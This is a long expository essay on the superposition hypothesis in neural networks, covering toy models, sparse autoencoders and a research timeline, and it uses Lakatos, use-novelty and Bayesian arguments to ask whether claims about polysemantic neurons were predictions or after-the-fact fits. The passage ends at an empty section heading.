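# Prediction and After-the-Fact Explanation in the Record of Superposition Research

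## Superposition, toy models and dictionary learning

Superposition is the hypothesis that an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has internal dimensions, because the properties can share dimensions, with some interference between them. The idea matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained networks, because it would explain why individual units are so often hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the best-known version of the hypothesis in September 2022, in a study of very small networks. Others have since used its vocabulary to describe many findings about large language models. Whether the theory predicted those findings or only provided terms for describing them depends on exactly what it claims and when people wrote the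 claims down.

### Features, directions and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns what it receives into a list of numbers, called its activations. A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, and one can picture the list as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions, one axis per neuron. In a language model, each layer produces a separate list for each token, which is a word or piece of a word.

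Interpretability researchers want to know what the arrow means, and they describe its meaning in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curved edge in a picture or a reference to a particular famous person. This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions of it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from Anthropic. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but that would exclude chemistry that a protein-structure network might pick up on before anyone understands it. Or it could be any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They wrote with the last version in mind, but conceded that it is slightly circular and did not commit to it. The field has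 not settled on a definition since, so any count of a network's features is also loose. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

Most of the work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, on which each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … . The features must combine linearly, but each one can be a very complicated function of the pixels or words. The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector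 near the one for "queen". One reason to expect directions is that a neuron computes a weighted sum of the layer below it, so it can pick out a direction in a single step, whereas a more complicated code would take several layers to read. Barez and colleagues accept a weak version of the hypothesis, on which some concepts have such directions, and list several counterexamples to the claim that all of them do.

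Interpretation would be simple if each feature direction lined up with its own neuron. There is pressure towards this in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, because the function makes the neuron axes different from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. Other parts of a network have no special axes. The residual stream, for example, is the running total that the layers of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) read from and add to, and it has no privileged basis.

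Even with a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They ruled out that it was detecting something the three have in common, because images they optimised to excite it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Such neurons make it much harder to trace how a network computes. If a neuron that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations between features.

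The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own axis, so their directions must run at angles to the axes and every neuron takes part in several features. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes, however, so finding them does not establish superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

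### Why there is room for extra features

A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for any fixed tolerance, the number of almost-orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with m. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of overlap, is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Two random directions in m dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/√m, which is about 0.1 in a hundred dimensions and 0.01 in ten thousand.

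Superposition causes interference, the false partial activation of one feature by another whose direction overlaps with it. If the directions of features A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.1, B will appear active at a tenth of full strength whenever A is fully active. One such error is small, but fifty at once could swamp the signal. How many features a network can store therefore depends on how many tend to be active together. Sparse features are absent from most inputs, so they seldom interfere with each other.

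The exponential figure is therefore too high. Elhage and colleagues took a better one from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a short set of measurements when most of the entries are zero. Recovering a list of n entries with at most k non-zero ones requires a number of measurements m at least of the order of k·log(n/k). If each feature is active with probability p, then k is roughly pn, and the number of dimensions m must be at least of the order of n·p·log(1/p). For a given p, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, by a factor that depends on p. Ignoring a constant, p = 0.01 gives about 22 features per dimension and p = 0.001 gives about 145. The constant is unknown, so these absolute figures are unreliable, but the steep dependence on sparsity holds whatever its value.

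### The toy model

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network to check a theory against. Elhage and colleagues got round this by making up the features. Their input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Every entry is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so that p = 1 − S is the chance that a feature is active. The network squeezes the n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore them:

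h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction Wᵢ of feature i. The hidden vector h is the compressed version. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same table turned on its side, measures how far h points along each feature's direction. The bias b shifts each output up or down by a fixed amount, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce a squared error in which each feature has a weight Iᵢ, its importance:

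L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Importance reflects that some features help a real network much more than others. In one of the basic experiments, n is 20, m is 5, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features, gives each its own perpendicular direction and drops the rest, however sparse they are. The loss for that linear case shows why. Up to details it is

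L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

and its two parts pull against each other. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is interference, and in a linear network an extra feature always adds at least as much of it as the feature is worth. Adding the ReLU changes the balance once features are sparse enough.

Elhage and colleagues built a second kind of toy network, which had to compute the absolute value of each feature, to test whether a network can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. They expected some of the toy networks' behaviour to carry over to real networks but were much less sure about the rest.

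### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are x′₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x′₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

If only feature 1 is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0. If only feature 2 is active, at 0.8, then h = −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8. Both reconstructions are exact. The single number h can represent either feature because its sign shows which one is active and its size shows how strongly. The ReLU is needed because without it the outputs for the first input would be 0.8 and −0.8. Under the linear loss above, with two features of importance 1, storing both this way adds 2 to the loss through interference, while dropping one adds only 1.

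Errors appear when both features are active. If both are 1, h is 0 and both outputs are 0, just as they are for an empty input. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, each wrong by 0.3. In general, each output is off by the smaller of the two values.

So the opposed arrangement makes errors only when both features are present, which has probability p². A network that keeps feature 1 and ignores feature 2 makes errors whenever feature 2 is present, which has probability p. A third option is to give the features nearly equal weights, about 0.71 each, so that both outputs are the average of the two inputs. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, found that these weights are best when features are common and both matter. He solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, in a comment published with the paper. With zero bias and two features of importance 1, the average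 losses are as follows.

| Weights | Average loss | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0]: keep feature 1, drop feature 2 | p/3 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.0167 |
| [0.71, 0.71]: store a blend | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.0160 |
| [1, −1]: store both, opposed | p²/3 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.0008 |

When both features are always present, superposition does no better than dropping one feature, and the blend does better than either. When each feature is present with probability p below 4/7, the opposed arrangement is the best of the three. At p = 0.05, its loss is a twentieth of the loss from dropping a feature.

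The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, superposition beats dropping feature 2 only when p is below about 0.18, because storing it interferes with the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues mapped which arrangement works best for each combination of sparsity and relative importance. They found sharp boundaries between the regions where each is best, which they call a phase change. In McGrath's solution, however, some of the transitions are smooth.

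The same reasoning extends to many features. If we group inputs by how many features are active, the group with one active feature accounts for more and more of the total loss as features become rarer. For those inputs, the ReLU removes the effect of every negative overlap, which then adds no loss, and a slightly negative bias can do the same for small positive overlaps.

### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

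In the toy model, the experimenter knows the features and can see which direction the network uses for each one. In a real network, researchers can inspect the activations but don't know the feature directions. They use dictionary learning, also called sparse coding, to try to recover them. This means looking for a long list of directions, called the dictionary, such that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of only a few of them.

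The method is much older than the 2022 paper, and so is its use on language. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) treated the vector for "tie" as a weighted sum of vectors for senses such as the garment, the drawn match and the physical act. A single vector can be split into such a sum in infinitely many ways, so they required all words to draw on a shared set of about 2,000 directions, with only a handful allowed for each word. The clothing direction used for "tie" then also has to be used for "shoe" and "jacket".

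A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does approximate dictionary learning on the activations of a larger one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses an encoder to turn an activation vector x into F feature activations, fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wᵢᵉⁿᶜ·x + bᵢᵉⁿᶜ), where F is usually much larger than the length of x. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = bᵈᵉᶜ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)Wᵢᵈᵉᶜ, in which Wᵢᵈᵉᶜ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣᵢ fᵢ(x)‖Wᵢᵈᵉᶜ‖. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty), which grows with each feature's activation and so pushes most activations to zero. Multiplying by the length of the direction stops the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and lengthening Wᵢᵈᵉᶜ to match. The researcher sets λ, which controls the trade-off between accurate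 reconstruction and sparsity, and also chooses F, so the number of features that an SAE can return is partly an input to the method. Getting interpretable features from an SAE also does not establish that the larger network was in superposition, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, dictionary learning can produce them without it.

### Timeline

Few of these ideas were new in 2022. Elhage and colleagues connected their work to compressed sensing, to theories of how populations of brain cells encode information, and to earlier speculation about superposition in interpretability research.

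- January 2016: Arora and colleagues describe the senses of a word as lying "in linear superposition" within its embedding, and use sparse coding to separate them. By superposition they mean that the sense vectors add up.
- 10 March 2020: Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, publish *Zoom In*. They propose that features correspond to directions, and use "superposition" for the spreading of a feature across many neurons, presumably to fit more features in. Chris Olah is also the corresponding author of the toy-model paper.
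- 14 September 2022: Elhage and colleagues publish the toy model.
- Late 2022: the AI safety company Conjecture tries a sparse autoencoder on artificial activations with known features, citing Anthropic's results as the motive, in its interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.
- 2023: the method moves to small language models. Anthropic's team applies it to a transformer with a single layer, and a separate group produces the work that Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, presented at a conference the following year.
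- 21 May 2024: Templeton and colleagues publish sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model in public use at the time.

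## How to tell a prediction from an after-the-fact fit

The timeline shows the order in which people wrote things down, but that order alone does not show how much credit a theory deserves. A theory gains nothing from predicting a result years in advance if everybody expected that result anyway, and it can gain a great deal from explaining a fact that astronomers recorded before its author was born. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the seventeenth century, mostly using examples from physics and astronomy.

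The usual terms are prediction and accommodation. In Dellsén's (2025) *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, a hypothesis accommodates data if its makers designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to.

### Lakatos on research programmes

Karl Popper held that scientists should name in advance an observation that would make them give up their theory. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, replied that scientists rarely do this. When a fact contradicts a good theory, they call it an anomaly and look for an explanation, or leave it for later. Lakatos thought this was often reasonable, so he judged research programmes (series of theories that people develop over years) rather than single hypotheses.

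Lakatos explained the parts of a research programme in a 1973 radio talk, later printed in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978). Every programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up. In Newton's case these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as how the atmosphere bends light or how many planets there are, which supporters adjust when something goes wrong. A shared set of problem-solving techniques, the positive heuristic, guides them in choosing what to adjust. If a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian may propose an unseen planet and calculate its mass and position. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier did this for Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune close to the calculated place.

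Suppose researchers revise a theory several times, each time changing some assumption to deal with an anomaly and keeping whatever had not been refuted. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls the resulting series of theories theoretically progressive if each new theory has more empirical content than the one before, meaning that it predicts "some novel, hitherto unexpected fact". He calls the series empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of this extra content. A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating.

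The Neptune calculation met both conditions. If astronomers had found no planet at the predicted position, the calculation would have been only theoretically progressive. If Adams and Le Verrier had instead declared Uranus an exception to the law of gravitation, that change would have met neither condition, because it would have predicted nothing beyond the orbit they already knew.

Taken literally, the definition makes a change degenerating if nobody has yet tested its new prediction. Lakatos himself was more lenient. He accepted a change as scientific if it was theoretically progressive, observed that confirmation can take an indefinite time, and asked critics to be lenient with young programmes because some need decades to develop. Others go further and say that nobody should judge a young, qualitative science by its predictions at all. Lakatos also held that nothing refutes a programme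 until a better one exists, so a degenerating programme is not necessarily false.

He argues that if we know swan A is white and generalise to all swans, finding that swan B is white is not progress, because a new fact must be improbable or even impossible given what we knew before. By this standard, finding polysemantic neurons in one more network adds little. He also says that a theory explains a given fact scientifically only if it also explains a new one. When a theory resolves a contradiction by reinterpreting words in a way that reduces its content, he calls this a linguistic reinterpretation. Describing a known property of language models in terms of superposition is a reinterpretation of this kind unless something further follows from the description.

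Nobody in interpretability has formally declared a hard core, but the superposition hypothesis is the obvious candidate. The protective belt would then include the definition of a feature, the arrangement of the feature directions, and the assumption that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers them. When an SAE returns something unexpected, a researcher can nearly always change the belt and keep the core. Lakatos would allow that, but he would ask whether the change had led to anything new.

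### Mercury's orbit and two kinds of novelty

A fact is most obviously new for a theory if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Philosophers call this temporal novelty. Readers usually take Lakatos to mean this kind of novelty, and in the radio talk he said that progressive programmes lead to unknown facts while degenerating ones only accommodate known facts. But in a footnote to the 1970 essay he says he is using "prediction" in a wide sense that includes "postdiction", which makes that reading less certain.

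Mercury's orbit shows the problem with using dates to tell a prediction from an after-the-fact fit. The planet's perihelion, its closest point to the sun, shifts slightly from one orbit to the next. Most of the shift comes from the pull of the other planets, but Newtonian theory left 43 arcseconds per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for decades when Einstein showed in November 1915 that general relativity accounted for all of it. By date, this was an after-the-fact fit, yet most people who hear the story feel that the theory earned as much credit as if astronomers had first measured the discrepancy the following year.

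According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it did not belong to the problem the theorist was trying to solve. He gave Mercury's orbit as an example because Einstein had not used it in constructing his theory. Michael Gardner later pointed out that whether a fact belongs to the problem and whether it was used to build the theory are different tests, since a theorist may have a fact in view as part of the problem and still not build the theory to fit it. Most philosophers have kept the test about use, which counts a fact as use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, however old the fact is. Mercury's orbit lacks temporal novelty but may have use-novelty.

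Whether it does is less clear than Zahar's example suggests. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's motion with a draft of the theory, which accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds (Janssen and Renn 2021, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*). Einstein kept developing the draft anyway. He gave it up towards the end of 1915 and then got the right figure quickly, because he could reuse the methods he had worked out with Besso (*Genesis of general relativity*, 2012). So Mercury was a check on his theories throughout, and *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) describes its role in 1913 the same way. A theorist who keeps trying theories until one passes a known check has used the check, even if the fact appears nowhere in the derivation. Historians and philosophers disagree about the case, and Douglas and Magnus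 (2013), in *State of the field*, list Zahar on one side and John Earman and Clark Glymour on the other.

John Worrall, who championed use-novelty alongside Zahar, later proposed a test that does not depend on knowing what Einstein was thinking. He asks whether a theorist would have needed the fact to arrive at the theory. If the theory can be reached without the fact, the fact can support it, whichever route the theorist took. Mercury's orbit does well on this test, because Einstein had other reasons for the equations of November 1915, and they contained no constant that he could have adjusted to get 43 arcseconds per century.

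Worrall's test also answers the most common complaint against use-novelty, that it makes a theory's standing depend on its author's private thoughts. But while dates are usually easy to establish, it is often hard to establish whether a result was used to build the theory. Douglas and Magnus suggest that in doubtful cases we presume accommodation and then ask how much support the result still gives. This is less severe than it may seem, because almost nobody now believes that accommodated evidence gives no support.

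### Why should prediction count for more?

Some philosophers have thought it shouldn't matter whether a hypothesis came before or after the data. The economist John Maynard Keynes, in a treatise on probability, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", and John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions were good for impressing the "ignorant vulgar". Keynes thought predictions seem more convincing because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. If the data then support the hypothesis, it has both that reason and the data behind it, while a hypothesis made up to fit the data has only the data. On his account, if we knew all the reasons for a hypothesis, knowing when it was proposed would add nothing.

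Accommodation is clearly harmless in some cases. In Colin Howson's example, an urn holds black and white tickets in unknown proportion. If we draw a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 300 of the draws are black, we conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. We built this conclusion entirely from the data, and the data still support it very well. This works only because we already have good reason to trust the general model of the urn and need the data just to fill in one number.

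An after-the-fact fit risks overfitting. Measurements contain errors, and a curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every point, errors included. It will then predict the next measurement badly. The Akaike information criterion, a standard statistical score, penalizes extra parameters. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability that a model's best-fitting curve gives the data and subtracts k, the number of adjustable parameters. A model with five parameters therefore scores better than one with two only if its log probability is more than 3 higher.

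Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny forms her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees everything before she starts. If we can compute and compare the scores of both theories, how the scientists arrived at their theories makes no difference. Otherwise, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Douglas and Magnus object that the argument covers only the step from noisy measurements to the pattern behind them, not the step from patterns to a theory that explains them. Hitchcock and Sober think it extends further, because a theory's assumptions about what exists can work like adjustable parameters.

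Another group of arguments treats a successful prediction as evidence about the person who made it. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both now assert the same sequence, but we would trust only the second person about toss 100. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1.6 in 10³⁰. So even if we had initially put the chance that this person had a reliable method at one in a billion, we should now be almost certain of it.

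Roger White made the argument more general in 2003 by comparing theorists to archers. If a theorist's theory fits data it wasn't designed to fit, that may be evidence that her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth. If she designed it to fit, she would have got the fit anyway, so we learn nothing about her aim. White thought prediction would keep this advantage even if we knew all her evidence, because nobody can see exactly how reliable a way of reasoning is. Most recent writers make the weaker claim that prediction matters only as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory without fudges. Dellsén objects that any stronger claim gives a mysterious importance to how a hypothesis came about.

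Marc Lange's variation on the coin example supports the weaker claim. Suppose the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. We then trust the person who watched them almost as much as the person who predicted them, because we can see the pattern ourselves. Advance prediction mattered in Maher's version because the sequence looked random, and only the predictor's success suggested that something tied it together. Worrall argues more bluntly in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher's account, properly analysed, reveals no scientifically significant way in which the order of theory and evidence matters.

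I find the weaker claim more convincing, and it fits interpretability well. Much of the evidence in interpretability comes from searching, which can produce false successes. An older study of child-rearing looked for links between many early experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs to test, some strong correlations were likely to arise by chance. Someone who searches a very long dictionary of features for one that suits a theory runs a similar risk. Writing a description of the feature before the search removes much of that risk.

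Accommodation has one advantage over prediction. Dellsén points out that scientists who already have a hypothesis may be tempted to manipulate data to fit it, whereas scientists who gathered the data first could not have done so. The temptation need not involve fraud, since a researcher hoping to confirm a prediction also decides which measurements to report.

### The same result with and without a free parameter

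A numerical example shows the effect of an adjustable parameter. Suppose we are 20% confident in a theory and 80% confident in its rivals, and then an experiment with 20 possible readings gives reading 7. To update our confidence with Bayes's rule, we multiply the odds on the theory, 1 to 4, by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the theory is true divided by its probability if the rivals are true.

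Suppose first that a theory implies only reading 7. Allowing for experimental error, it gives reading 7 a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other 19 readings. Under the rival theories, all 20 readings are equally likely, so reading 7 has a probability of 0.05. If we then observe reading 7, the likelihood ratio is 18, the odds become 18 to 4, and our confidence in the theory rises from 20% to 82%.

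If the theory has a free parameter with 20 equally plausible settings, one for each reading, then one setting gives reading 7 a probability of 0.9 and the other 19 each give it 0.1/19. The average over the settings is (1/20 × 0.9) + (19/20 × 0.1/19) = 0.05, the same as for the rivals. The ratio is 1 and our confidence stays at 20%, although the theory fits the result well once we choose the right setting. The table adds two intermediate cases.

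| What the theory implied beforehand | Probability of reading 7 on the theory | Probability on the rivals | Confidence in the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 7 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 82% |
| One of 10 readings, including 7 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 32% |
| Any of the 20 readings | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Reading 7, which the rivals also expected | 0.90 | 0.80 | 22% |

The common mistake is to choose the setting after seeing the result and then treat the theory as if it had always had that setting. That would change the 20% in the third row to 82%. Before the experiment, the version of the theory set to 7 had only a twentieth of the theory's 20%, or 1%. The result raises that version to 18% and lowers the other 19 versions to almost nothing, so the theory as a whole stays at 20%.

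Worrall describes the same effect in the wave theory of light. The theory doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. If we shine sodium light through two slits, we can calculate its wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark bands. The bands then fit the theory with that wavelength, but they support it only if we already have independent grounds for thinking that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. If we then use the same wavelength to correctly predict the pattern from a single slit, that success supports the wave theory itself.

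These calculations don't use dates. If reading 7 had been public for 50 years, the first row would still apply to a theory that implied it without adjustment. The rule needs care with old evidence, because a fact we already know has probability 1, which nothing can raise. Howson's answer is to use the probabilities we would have assigned if we had not known the fact. In the last row, a prediction made years in advance raises the theory's probability by two percentage points, because its rivals also led us to expect the result. So Keynes and Howson are right that timing adds nothing when we know exactly what a theory implied and what it left open.

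In superposition research, we mostly don't distinguish predictions from after-the-fact fits. The toy model has equations, but people usually state the claims about language models in words, and nobody has listed all the choices those words leave open, such as what counts as a feature and which settings to use for a sparse autoencoder. A dated document helps because it shows what someone committed to before they could adjust those choices to suit the result.

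### Dates and the five questions

This report dates a claim by the earliest public document that states it. The claim is a prediction in time only if that document came out before the test result. If the claim and the result first appear in the same paper, the claim counts as coming after the result unless an earlier document shows otherwise. This rule can be unfair to researchers who made a prediction but told nobody. Douglas and Magnus also describe a scientist who secretly collects the evidence and then announces a prediction, which the rule would wrongly accept, though they think such deception is rare.

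It also matters whether a claim was written before or after 21 May 2024, when Anthropic published its dictionary-learning results for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anyone writing after that could use published features from a large commercial model. A claim written in 2025 about a test in 2026 is still a prediction, but its writer had much more evidence than Elhage and colleagues had in 2022. This report therefore labels each claim twice, by whether it was written before or after its test and by whether it was written before or after 21 May 2024.

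With the dates settled, the record of a claim comes down to five questions.

1. When did someone write the claim down, and how firmly? The philosopher Eric Barnes argues that prediction comes in degrees, because the more strongly a theorist endorses a theory, the more strongly she predicts what follows from it. A remark that something might happen earns less when it does, and loses less when it doesn't.

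2. What did people already know? This includes results from neighbouring fields and earlier networks, as well as anything the claim's authors had seen for themselves. An old fact can still count if the authors did not need it to reach the theory, but where the record leaves that unclear, the presumption is that they accommodated it.

3. Would rival accounts have led people to expect the same? The comparison should be with a specific alternative that was available at the time. A result that would surprise nobody who had never heard of superposition belongs in the last row of the table, however early the prediction.

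4. What did the test find? A test on a toy network and a test on a language model bear on different claims, and a partial success should count as partial. It also helps to know whether the researchers chose their measure before they saw the data.

5. Did the repair, if any, predict anything new? When a result goes against a theory, its supporters usually change an assumption in the protective belt. Lakatos's conditions apply to the changed version. If it implies nothing beyond the result that prompted it, it is an accommodation. If it implies something further that nobody has tested, the repair is theoretically progressive and the rest of the question stays open.

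## Polysemantic neurons, the facts the toy model was built to explain

Near the end of the 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether their toy models resemble real networks. They answer that their "best validation" is whether the models' predictions agree with what researchers have observed about polysemantic neurons. To the best of their knowledge the predictions did agree, and they gave four examples:

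- Polysemantic neurons exist. They form in toy networks that have a nonlinear hidden layer, and researchers have found them in many real networks.
- Cleanly interpretable neurons and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, in toy and real networks alike.
- In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers have a larger share of polysemantic neurons.
- In transformer language models, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. (MLP layers are the parts of a transformer made of ordinary neurons.)

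Researchers had made all four observations before anyone trained the toy models, and the existence of polysemantic neurons had prompted the superposition hypothesis.

### What researchers already knew

Researchers were discussing polysemantic neurons before the superposition hypothesis. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the discussion in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons, and to a 2017 article in which Olah and colleagues described neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". Geoffrey Hinton had discussed the possibility in 1981. In the 1960s, neuroscientists were already discussing how many things a single brain cell responds to, according to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. The theory therefore gets almost no credit for predicting that polysemantic neurons exist.

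The mix of clean and polysemantic neurons has a better claim to count as use-novel. It appeared in the toy network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values, which had 100 features and 40 neurons, with each feature 0.8 times as important as the one before. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can serve only 20 features this way. When each feature was active in 30% of inputs, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number became highly polysemantic and took on the less important features. At 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic.

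Depending on how often features occur, the toy network's neurons can be all clean, all polysemantic, or a mixture. When they are a mixture, the toy layer looks like a real one. Many of its neurons have one strong "primary" feature and one or more weaker ones, so their highest activations would look clean and their lower ones mixed. *Softmax Linear Units*, an earlier 2022 paper from the same research group, had described language-model neurons that behave this way. This likeness is better evidence for the theory than the mere existence of polysemantic neurons, because nobody built the pattern into the toy network, though its creators rightly called the likeness "only suggestive". But nobody knew how often features occur in a real layer, so the theory could have fitted any mixture, and it gains little support from fitting the one researchers had already seen.

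The toy experiments could still have counted against the superposition hypothesis. *Zoom In* had proposed it two and a half years earlier, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that a neural network could learn superposition. Linear networks never do, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that one could comfortably dismiss the hypothesis if nonlinear networks could not either. The experiments showed that small networks learn superposition readily. This established that superposition is possible but left open whether it is the reason real neurons are polysemantic.

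### Rare features in late layers, and in early ones

The toy model alone does not imply that polysemantic neurons should become more common with depth. Elhage and colleagues get that result by also assuming that features in later layers of InceptionV1 are rarer. This is sensible for images, because early layers detect edges, which are nearly everywhere, while later layers detect things like floppy ears, which most pictures don't contain.

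The extremely polysemantic neurons in language models need a different explanation, because they appear in the early layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the first MLP layer may have to work out what each token means. The token "die", for example, is an English verb, a German article, and a word in both Dutch and Afrikaans. A feature such as "die, in Afrikaans" would be very rare, so under the toy model we would expect a great deal of polysemanticity.

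Each explanation is reasonable alone, but together they put the rare features at the end of one network and at the beginning of another, in both cases where researchers had already found the polysemantic neurons. If the first MLP layer had been full of clean neurons, one could have argued that it handles common properties of words, such as whether they are nouns. Feature rarity therefore works like the adjustable setting in the example of the 20 readings. The evidence for the language-model observation is also thin, since Elhage and colleagues report it as their experience and not as a count. Later probing of individual neurons, summarised in the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), also found polysemantic neurons in the early layers. But it found dedicated neurons for high-level features in the middle layers, which fits less well with the idea that high-level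 features are the rare ones.

### Does polysemanticity rise with sparsity?

In discussing InceptionV1, Elhage and colleagues say a "major prediction" of their model is that superposition and polysemanticity increase as sparsity increases. This is the only statement in their list that goes beyond what people already knew. Testing it would require measuring how rare features are in several layers or models, using a method that does not depend on the neurons or the theory, and then checking whether the layers or models with rarer features have more polysemantic neurons.

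Nobody appears to have done this in a language model. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed among their open questions whether anyone could estimate how sparse and how important the features of a real network are. They suggested training models of different sizes, or with different amounts of regularization, and trying to infer this from the losses and from how often neurons fire. An estimate made that way would depend on the theory it was supposed to test. Using the firing rates of sparse-autoencoder features has a similar problem, because the training penalty pushes those features to fire rarely.

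The closest study covered in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a long survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), is by Liu and colleagues (2025), who treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature. How often a token occurs in text is easy to count without assuming anything about superposition. But the study examined how loss changes with a model's width, and it measured only the language-model head, the last step, which turns activations into scores for the next token. It did not measure the intermediate layers, where the neurons are.

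Sparsity may also be the wrong thing to measure. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied a slightly different toy model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), published a month after the Anthropic paper. In their model, what mattered was a feature's kurtosis, which for a feature that averages zero is the average of its fourth power divided by the square of the average of its square. When kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of middling importance can each receive a fraction of a dimension. Below 3, in the regime they analysed, each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

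For a feature that is active with probability p and then takes a random value between −1 and 1, the average square is p/3 and the average fourth power is p/5, so the kurtosis is (p/5)/(p/3)² = 1.8/p. This exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6, and at p = 0.05 it is 36. So rare features have high kurtosis, as the major prediction requires. But a feature that is present in every input, usually weakly and occasionally very strongly, can also have a kurtosis above 3. A test that recorded only how often features occur would miss such features. The test would also have to compare networks with the same activation function, because the Redwood team found that some functions produce more polysemanticity than others at the same sparsity.

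In Lakatos's terms, the prediction makes the theory theoretically progressive. It is well supported in toy networks but has remained untested in language models since September 2022.

### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

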